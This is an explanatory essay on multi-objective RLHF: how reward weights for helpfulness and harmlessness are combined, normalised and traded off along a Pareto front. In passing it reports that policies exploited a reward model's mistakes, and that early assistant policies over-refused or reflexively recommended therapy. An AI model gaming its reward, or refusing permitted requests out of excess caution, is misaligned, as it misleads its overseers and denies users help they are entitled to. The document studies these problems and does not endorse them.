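# Several Objectives or Several Groups: Known and Learned Weights in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

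## Background: rewards, preferences and weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Usually, people compare responses, and a second model is trained on these comparisons to score any response with a single number, called the reward. The language model is then trained to produce responses with high rewards.

A single score can be too little when a developer cares about several qualities of a response, such as how much it helps and how little harm it could do. The developer may then keep a separate score for each quality. Adding up the scores requires a weight for each quality, and the people who use the model may disagree about the weights. Research on separate scores is called multi-objective RLHF, and research on disagreement between people is called multi-group RLHF. The two are easy to confuse because they share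 so much algebra.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text into three parts. Instruction tuning teaches format and the basics of following requests, preference tuning includes RLHF, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks with checkable answers. Weighting is mostly a problem for preference tuning, because tact and caution can't be checked against a correct answer.

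### From comparisons to a reward model

Annotators see a prompt and two or more responses, and pick the one they like best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, which is why annotators compare responses instead of grading them.

To get from picks to scores, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Its assumption is that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly, and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

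$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference in their rewards. Two responses with the same reward split the votes evenly. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

The reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer with an output that produces one number. They then train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its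 InstructGPT models and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in that dataset produced a much larger number of comparisons.

Comparisons only show differences in reward. Adding five to the reward of every response doesn't change the choices the formula predicts, so the zero point is a convention. OpenAI set it so that the example answers its contractors wrote had an average reward of zero.

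The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same reward function. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the estimated reward. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If 73 out of 100 people pick $y_1$ over $y_2$, a Bradley-Terry fit returns a reward gap of about 1 and treats the other 27 votes as noise. But the votes would be the same if 73 people firmly wanted $y_1$ and 27 just as firmly wanted $y_2$. Telling these cases apart requires repeated choices by the same people, or at least several people's labels on the same pair, but to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

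### From a reward model to a policy

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This probability distribution is called the policy. During reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well.

If training optimizes a reward model's score too far, the score no longer means much, because the model is an estimate and is least reliable on text unlike the text it was fitted to. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained a policy against the first and scored it with the second. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training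 samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, as one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit the first model's mistakes.

The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the language model as it stood before this step. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

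The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero if the policy has not changed. If every response the policy now writes is ten times as likely as before, it is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

For a given prompt this objective has an exact solution:

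$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

So the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards reward, and $\beta$ controls how steep the tilt is. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards that differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy writes the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000 to one, and the worse response has in effect disappeared. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a popular shortcut, uses this solution to fit the policy to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.)

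The penalty's importance varies a lot in practice. Ziegler and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style, relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic because they asked annotators to judge only style. In a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward, letting the policy drift further from the reference model raised the reward but made the text less natural. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at only 0.001 and suspected the penalty was unnecessary. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 0.1 raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%.

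### Several scores for one response

Everything so far uses one reward per response, but people often find it hard to give an overall verdict. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) gives the example of comparing two essays, which is easier on novelty, clarity or correctness alone than on all of them together. When Anthropic built its assistant, it had annotators choose the more helpful response in one set of comparisons and the more harmful response in another. Bai and colleagues report that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict.

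An objective is one such criterion with its own reward function. With $m$ objectives, each response gets a reward vector $(r_1, \dots, r_m)$, with one score per objective. A policy's reward vector is the average of the reward vectors of the responses it writes.

The example used throughout the following sections has two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and one prompt with three possible responses. The scores are invented.

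| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer | 1 | 0 |
| B, a hedged answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C, a refusal | 0 | 1 |

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model that reads the desired balance between helpfulness and harmlessness from its prompt, and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

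Giving the refusal full marks for harmlessness matches what happened at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues reasoned that a curt refusal was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score, and that it was easier to learn than being helpful. Some of their early policies were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Response B is closer to what OpenAI later aimed for with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that rewards safety and helpfulness jointly, and reports that it moved models away from flat refusals towards partial answers and safer alternatives.

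With a single reward, the best of the three would be the one with the highest number. Reward vectors can't always be ranked, but one vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A careless hedge that scored (0.3, 0.3) would be lower than B on both objectives, so one could reject it without knowing anyone's priorities. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) applies the same definition to whole policies.

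Nothing of the kind works on A, B and C:

- A beats B on helpfulness (1 against 0.4) and loses on harmlessness (0 against 0.4).
- B beats C on helpfulness (0.4 against 0) and loses on harmlessness (0.4 against 1).
- A beats C on helpfulness (1 against 0) and loses on harmlessness (0 against 1).

None of the three responses dominates another. If they are the only options, all three are on the Pareto front, which is the set of options that no other option dominates. Moving along the front always means giving up some of one objective to gain some of another.

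To choose between points on the front one needs further information about priorities, and the usual way to supply it is a weight vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_m)$, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Linear scalarisation uses the weights to turn a reward vector back into a single number:

$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_m r_m.$$

Someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness gives A a total of 0.8, B 0.4 and C 0.2. Someone with the weights swapped gives A 0.2, B 0.4 and C 0.8. They agree on every score in the table but rank the responses in opposite orders.

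While training InstructGPT, OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains, these were what the company really cared about. OpenAI never wrote down a weight vector for either stage, but its instructions prioritised much the same criteria differently.

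### Two questions about the weights

One question about weights is whether they are known before training starts or must be learned. Xiong and Singh observe that earlier work typically takes the weights as given, although in practice they are usually unknown. Asking people for their weights may not help much. A user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness would naturally ask for (0.75, 0.25), but Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, warn that the resulting model may still not behave as the user had in mind. Developers, too, often cannot tell what a set of weights will do until they have trained a model with it.

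The number of weightings to serve also varies. A developer may want one balance for a single model used throughout an application, or may need to serve several groups. A group is a set of people assumed to weigh the objectives in the same way, and can be as small as a single user. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers thought it impossible to train one system whose trade-offs everyone would endorse, and suggested models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups.

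The number of weightings and whether they must be learned can vary independently. A company with a medical product and a game may write down one weight vector for each, so it has two weightings and nothing to learn. A single user may have only one weighting but be unable to state it, so someone has to estimate it from the user's choices.

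## Known weights: training on a fixed weighted sum

When a developer has one reward function per objective and has chosen the weights before training, the simplest method is to compute the weighted sum of the rewards for each response and train on it as a single reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that most multi-objective RLHF works this way because it lets developers reuse the standard pipeline.

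### From several rewards to one

With weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ the developer wants the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_m r_m(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Once the weights are fixed, the sum in brackets is a function that assigns one number to each response. Write it as $w \cdot r(x,y)$. The formula is then the ordinary single-reward objective with $w \cdot r$ in place of $r$, and it has the same kind of solution:

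$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(w \cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In this example, the full answer A, the hedged answer B and the refusal C have reward vectors (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The reference model writes each a third of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. Equal weights give totals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Dividing by 0.1 and exponentiating gives about 148, 55 and 148, and rescaling these to sum to one gives the first row below.

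| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

No choice of weights puts the hedged answer first, a limit of weighted sums that the next section covers. The table also shows that behaviour responds unevenly to weights. Moving the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly doubles A's share, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about one percentage point. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a power system whose designer wants to double the average output. Doubling the reward for output may not achieve this, even if the total reward is a plain weighted sum.

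The solution can also be written in terms of policies instead of rewards. Let $\pi_i$ be the best policy for objective $i$ alone, at the same $\beta$. Then $\exp(r_i/\beta)$ is proportional to $\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$\pi_w \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \prod_{i=1}^m \left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{w_i} = \;\prod_{i=1}^m \pi_i^{\,w_i}.$$

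The reference model cancels because the weights sum to one, leaving the weighted geometric mean of the single-objective policies, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Combining the policies this way differs from switching between them at random. In the example, the helpfulness-only policy writes A 99.7% of the time, B 0.25% and C 0.005%. The harmlessness-only policy has the probabilities of A and C swapped. Choosing between the two policies by coin flip would produce B 0.25% of the time, but the policy for equal weights writes it 16% of the time. A geometric mean is low whenever one of its inputs is very low. A is nearly impossible under one policy and C under the other, so B becomes more likely even though both policies rarely write it.

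### Four ways to get there

The direct method is to run reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Every new weight vector needs a new run, and small changes in the weights can change the result a lot, so covering the range of possible weightings takes many runs. Several methods from 2023 and 2024 tried to reduce the compute this requires.

MODPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps one run per weight vector but removes the reinforcement learning. It extends the DPO shortcut to several objectives. Suppose annotators have compared responses for helpfulness, and a reward model $r_2$ for harmlessness already exists. The total is $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, so helpfulness is the total minus $w_2 r_2$, divided by $w_1$. As in DPO, differences in the total equal $\beta$ times differences in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The chance that an annotator finds $y_1$ more helpful than $y_2$ is therefore

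$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right] - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(y_1) - r_2(y_2)\big]\right).$$

Training adjusts $\pi$ until this formula fits the recorded choices. The last term, called the margin, is the only one that involves harmlessness.

Comparing A and C shows the margin's effect. A leads C by 1 on helpfulness, so 73% of annotators pick it. Ordinary DPO on these choices would make A about 22,000 times as likely as C. In MODPO with equal weights, A's deficit of 1 on harmlessness makes the margin term contribute +1. That term alone accounts for the 73%, so training leaves A and C equally likely, as in the table.

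Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The method reached trade-offs at least as good as those from retraining, using about a third of the computation.

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) avoid a separate training run for each weight vector. They fine-tune one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the copies' parameters, using the reward weights as proportions. Two objectives need two runs, after which any weighting requires only a new average.

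The derivation above doesn't show that averaging parameters should work, because the exact policy averages log-probabilities, and a network's log-probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis and can prove it close to optimal only in a simplified setting with quadratic rewards, but their experiments support it. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summarisation with two rewards and compared the front from soups with the one from repeated retraining, using a measure on which lower is better. Retraining scored slightly better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367), and soups scored slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Networks trained from scratch don't average well. Rame and colleagues attribute the success of soups to the shared starting point, which keeps the fine-tuned copies close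 together.

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the geometric mean again, this time during text generation. Their method, MOD, runs all the single-objective models side by side. At each step, it raises each model's probability for every possible next token to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results across models and picks the token with the highest product. The models must share a tokenizer but may differ in size, and the weights can change between requests.

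They also showed that parameter averaging can fail. If two models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is equivalent to averaging their log-probabilities, so soups are exact. But flipping the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, because the signs cancel when the matrices are multiplied. Yet averaging the flipped model with the original can ruin the result. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, MOD achieved 12.8% more reward overall than soups. It did worse than full retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour.

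MOD is approximate because its formula holds for whole responses, but the method applies it token by token. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce quality. MOD also uses a lot of memory because it keeps several models loaded.

| Method | What it combines | Training runs | Does it give the exact policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Rewards | One per weight vector | Yes, if training reaches the optimum |
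| MODPO | Comparisons on one objective, reward models for the others | One per weight vector | Yes, on the same condition |
| Rewarded soups | Parameters | One per objective | No guarantee |
| MOD | Next-token probabilities | One per objective | For whole responses, not token by token |

Later work mostly builds on these methods. Kim and colleagues treat fine-tuning and MOD as interchangeable ways to get a policy for a given weight vector, and ask which weight vectors are worth obtaining a policy for. Their algorithm lays a grid over the possible weightings and trains a new policy only where it cannot prove that an existing one is good enough. At the end it can discard policies that have become redundant. Another line of work, from 2026, examines the training run itself and finds that the weights a developer specifies often differ from those that take effect.

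### What a weight is worth

A weight says how much one unit of a reward counts, so it means nothing until the size of the unit is fixed. Suppose the helpfulness scores in the example are all multiplied by three and the weights stay at (0.5, 0.5). The total becomes

$$0.5 \times 3r_1 + 0.5\, r_2 = 2\,(0.75\, r_1 + 0.25\, r_2).$$

The developer is now in effect training with weights of (0.75, 0.25). The factor of 2 does the same as halving $\beta$, so the policy also tilts more steeply. A's share goes from 0.42 to more than 0.99. (Adding a constant to a reward still makes no difference.)

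Reward models trained on comparisons have this problem too, even though they share the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model. On that scale, the size of a reward gap reflects how much annotators agree. If 88% of them agree on which of two responses is less harmful and 73% agree on which is more helpful, the gaps are about 2 and 1. Equal weights would then count the harmlessness gap twice as much, although nobody decided that it mattered twice as much.

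Rewards from different sources are even harder to compare. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical system that combines pass-or-fail checks with the unbounded output of a reward model. If the developer simply adds these rewards, the ones with larger ranges dominate and smaller but critical signals get lost. To prevent this, the system samples many responses from the model before reinforcement learning starts and records the mean and standard deviation of each reward. Training then uses these fixed numbers to put every reward on the same scale. Each weight is then the value of one standard deviation of its reward, as measured on the starting model. The rescaled total is still a fixed weighted sum if the weights don't change, though the Quark system goes on to adjust them.

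Other methods rescale the rewards continually during training. Most build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. ("Group" here means the set of responses, not a group of people.) With several rewards, practitioners usually add them up first and then normalise the total.

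Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that this order throws away information. Imagine two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. In one case the better response passes one check and the worse response passes none. In another case the better response passes both. GRPO assigns advantages of +0.71 and −0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a lead of 1 and a lead of 2. GDPO normalises each reward separately, multiplies it by its weight and only then adds:

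$$A = w_1\,\frac{r_1 - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + \dots + w_m\,\frac{r_m - \text{mean}(r_m)}{\text{std}(r_m)}.$$

The better response now gets +0.71 in the first case and +1.41 in the second. A further normalisation over the whole training batch then keeps the overall size of these values stable.

Normalising each reward separately solves the problem of units, because tripling a reward also triples its standard deviation and the factor cancels. But the standard deviation is taken over responses to one prompt, so the relative weight of the objectives differs between prompts. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and the model samples two responses. One is useful and scores 1 on helpfulness and 0.98 on harmlessness, and the other is useless and scores 0 and 1. With equal weights on the raw scores, the useful response gets 0.99 and the useless one gets 0.5. After separate normalisation,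 the useful response has an advantage of +0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for harmlessness. These add up to zero, so the model learns nothing from this prompt, even though the responses differ by 1 in helpfulness and only 0.02 in harmlessness. The effect is usually weaker with more responses per prompt, but the weight on a raw reward is still $w_i$ divided by a standard deviation that varies between prompts and shifts as the policy changes.

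A weight of 0.5 in GDPO therefore sets how much a response's standing relative to other responses to the same prompt counts. It doesn't preserve the trade-off intended by a developer who chose 0.5 because one unit of harm is worth one unit of help. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that separate normalisation can generally distinguish two responses with equal weighted totals, while summing first cannot, and presents this as an advantage. But if we take the weights literally, two such responses are equally good by definition, so this is an odd advantage. The case of one check against two is a better argument for separate normalisation, because there GRPO obscures a difference in the total itself.

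GDPO helps in practice, at least sometimes. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools correctly and in the right format. With GDPO instead of GRPO, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish responses that pass one check from those that pass two, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

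*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference between GDPO and GRPO. The paper trained coding models on seven rewards, with weights from 0.05 for valid syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. GDPO's average score on four coding benchmarks was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's at three model sizes, and 1.6 points higher at the largest. The paper's own method, which scored higher than both at every size, keeps the weighted sum and changes only GRPO's divisor, replacing the standard deviation of the total reward with a quantity based on the correlations between rewards. All responses to a prompt share this divisor, so it affects the size of the training step on that prompt but not the trade-off between objectives. The weights keep their literal meaning and remain just as sensitive to the units of each reward.

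Even with sensible units, a weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for staying under 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of overlong answers on the AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. It clearly rose only when they lowered the weight to 0.25. Their explanation is that keeping answers short is much easier to learn than getting them right, and that training tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever its weight.

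Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length then relaxed the limit steadily, as intended. But the second objective is now "correct and short" instead of brevity alone, so its reward depends on the first.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a more general account of how training on a total can hurt one of its parts. Suppose training takes a small step that tilts the policy towards a higher total. To a first approximation, the average reward on objective $i$ then changes in proportion to

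$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,\, w \cdot r) = w_1\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_1) + \dots + w_m\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_m),$$

where the covariance is taken over the policy's own responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. An objective improves if responses with a high total also tend to score well on it. If A, B and C are equally likely and the weights are (0.9, 0.1), harmlessness has a covariance of about −0.13 with the total, so the first step reduces it. Nobody would be surprised by that with such lopsided weights. The same thing can happen to an objective with a large weight, however, if an easier objective varies more and pulls the other way.

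Lu and Jiang trained small models to be accurate, concise and clear, and compared nine existing ways of combining the objectives, including a plain weighted sum. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, under the same procedure, only the plain weighted sum had this problem. The closed-form policy cannot explain this difference, because it describes the result of perfect training, and real training may stall or move in the wrong direction before reaching it. To address the problem, Lu and Jiang raise an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. This raised the Qwen2.5 model's final accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 36% to 44%. It also means that the weights at the end of training may differ from the ones the developer chose.

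### Whether several objectives remain

One can reasonably object that none of this is a multi-objective problem. If the weights are known and the combination is linear, the weighted sum of the average rewards equals the average of the weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues make this point for tasks with many steps, where a developer can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and then use any standard method. A developer who has the reward vector and the weights faces the same optimisation problem, with the same best policy, as one who has only the totals. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, put the position in a more general form in his reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

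This is correct about the optimum. The reasons to keep the rewards separate come from the work before and after the optimisation.

If annotators give only overall verdicts, the data reflect their own weighting of the objectives, and the developer has no separate scores to weight. Judging each objective separately avoids this, and Xiong and Singh observed that people find separate judgements easier to make. Separate judgements also allow different kinds of evidence for different objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) lists systems that collect separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, labels for particular categories of error, or ratings of several attributes. Learning may also be easier, because in large problems the expected reward on each objective can be easier to estimate than the expected total, as Roijers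 and colleagues note.

Separate rewards also let designers see what went wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase when it could have swerved. With a single reward, its designers can learn only that swerving had an expected value 3.451 lower. With separate rewards, they might learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. They could then ask whether the robot had misjudged the risk to the dog or whether the weight on that risk was too high, two faults that need different fixes. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) applies this idea to Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, by comparing the agent's prediction for each part of the reward with what it actually received. Separate scores are useful in training language models for the same reason,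 because in runs like Lu and Jiang's the total can keep rising while accuracy falls.

Finally, the weights can change. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to a paper by Sutton and three colleagues, argues that an agent with a reward vector can act on its current goal while learning about goals it may have later, which is hard to do with a single number. A language model developer who has kept the separate reward models can add up their scores again with new weights, and one who has kept the single-objective policies can apply new weights through soups or MOD without further training. Neither is possible with the totals alone. At equal weights, the full answer and the refusal both score 0.5, so a developer who has only the totals can't tell which to favour when harmlessness starts to matter more.

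## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Whether a weighted sum can reach every trade-off depends on whether the policy may randomise, and on whether one judges single responses or averages over many. Papers that propose other ways of combining rewards commonly argue that it cannot. Xiong and Singh, for example, write that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one". The running example seems to support them, since no weights put the hedged answer B first.

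### One response or a mixture

Suppose the policy must pick one of the three responses and always write it. B scores 0.4 on both objectives, so its total is 0.4 whatever the weights. The full answer A totals $w_1$ and the refusal C totals $1 - w_1$, so at least one of them scores 0.5 or more. Maximising the weighted sum therefore never selects B, although neither A nor C dominates it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove the general result for deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation: maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal policy, but some Pareto-optimal policies may not be optimal for any weights.

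If the policy chooses A or C with equal probability, its average reward vector is (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both objectives. So once the policy can randomise, B is no longer on the Pareto front. The front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and B lies below it. Maximising a weighted sum doesn't select B because mixing A and C does better on average.

The same holds in general. Choosing at random between two policies gives an average reward vector on the straight line between theirs, so the set of achievable vectors is convex. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides whose corners come from deterministic policies. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that when the set is a polytope, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards for some positive weights.

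For any point on the front, the vectors that are better on every objective form a convex region, and none of them is achievable. If the achievable set is also convex, a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two objectives) can always separate it from that region. The slope of this line gives the weights of a sum that the point maximizes.

The result has conditions, and some of them matter for language models:

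- The available policies must include mixtures. A model that always picks its most probable next token writes one response per prompt, which brings back the deterministic case. A network of limited size may also be unable to represent some mixtures, although a developer could choose between two networks at random for each request.
- The weights must be positive. With all the weight on helpfulness, two equally helpful answers tie even if one is more harmful.
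- An action must have the same consequences whichever objective scores it. This holds when all the reward models score the same text. It could fail if a developer trained on conversations and gave each objective its own simulated user. The achievable set would still be convex for policies that use the whole conversation so far, but Grand-Clément notes that maximising even an equally weighted sum of two objectives then becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

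### Ties and the KL penalty

Training with weights for which a mixture is optimal may not produce that mixture. At equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 0.5, so a training algorithm could return any of these policies. At weights of (0.51, 0.49), the best policy always writes A. Almost the whole front is therefore optimal only at equal weights, and any other weights lead to one of its two ends.

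Qiu and colleagues conclude that linear weights can give poor control even where they can reach every trade-off, and prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation. This method multiplies the policy's shortfall from the best achievable score on each objective by that objective's weight, and minimises the largest result. In the example, the best achievable score is 1 on both objectives. Equal weights then select the even mixture of A and C, and weights of (0.75, 0.25) select the policy that writes A three quarters of the time. If the policy must always write the same response, equal weights select B, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for A or C.

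The KL penalty used in most RLHF also breaks ties, so each weight vector has exactly one optimal policy. Suppose two different policies tied for the best penalised total at the same weights. A coin flip between them would have the average of their rewards, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be lower than the average of theirs, because KL divergence is strictly convex. The coin flip would therefore have a higher penalised total than either policy, which contradicts the assumption that they were the best.

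With the same reference model and $\beta = 0.1$ as before, equal weights give average rewards of (0.48, 0.48). Weights of (0.55, 0.45) give (0.68, 0.29), and weights of (0.6, 0.4) give (0.83, 0.15). Intermediate weights now produce intermediate trade-offs, but the average rewards fall slightly below the line between A and C.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which a weighted sum can reach the entire Pareto front. If each objective has the same KL penalty and the policy visits every state with some minimum probability, every weight vector has a unique optimum, and each Pareto-optimal trade-off is the optimum for some weights. This applies to the front for the penalised objectives and to exact optima, which real training may not find.

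### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced trade-offs

A developer who wants to offer users a range of models might train one for each of several evenly spaced weight vectors. The resulting trade-offs are usually unevenly spaced, because equal changes in the weights can change behaviour by different amounts, as in the running example.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a point that moves along the front at a varying speed as the weight changes. For a single prompt and two objectives, with weight $w$ on the first, they derive the speed exactly. It can be written as

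$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r_1 - r_2),$$

where the variance is over the responses that the optimal policy for $w$ writes. The square root only varies between 0.71 and 1, so the variance does most of the work. It is large when the policy is torn between responses that favour different objectives, and small once the policy has settled on one of them. In the example, the speed is about 6 at equal weights and 0.22 at (0.8, 0.2), so the same change in weight moves the trade-off about 27 times as far at the first point.

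A smaller $\beta$ makes this worse. At $\beta = 0.01$, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.51 increases A's share from 50% to 88%.

Their algorithm, SURF, corrects the spacing. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy for each, and measures the distance between neighbouring reward vectors. It uses these distances to estimate how far along the front each policy lies, then chooses new weights that should divide the front into equal lengths. It repeats this several times, continuing each policy's training from where it stopped.

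Jiang and colleagues compared SURF with evenly spaced weights at the same training budget. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with one reward for the quality of summaries and another for their faithfulness to the source. SURF reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring trade-offs from 0.65 to 0.30 of the average gap. It also reduced the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest from 5.89 to 2.93, though this second result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.35 across ten evaluation batches of 64 prompts. Rewarded soups, the method that averages parameters, did much worse than either, with a ratio of 161. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small model and short training may explain this.

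"Evenly spaced" here means equal distances in reward units, so tripling the helpfulness scores would change the weights SURF selects. Equal distances in reward also may not look like equal differences to a user.

### Averaging first or combining first

So far the reward vectors have been averages over everything a policy writes. A weighted sum gives the same result whether one averages or combines the rewards first, but for other rules the order can make a large difference.

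Suppose we score a policy by its worst objective. If we apply this rule to each response, A and C score 0 and B scores 0.4. A coin flip between A and C also scores 0, because both responses do, so B wins. If we instead apply the rule to average rewards, the coin flip averages 0.5 on each objective, so it scores 0.5 and beats B, which still scores 0.4.

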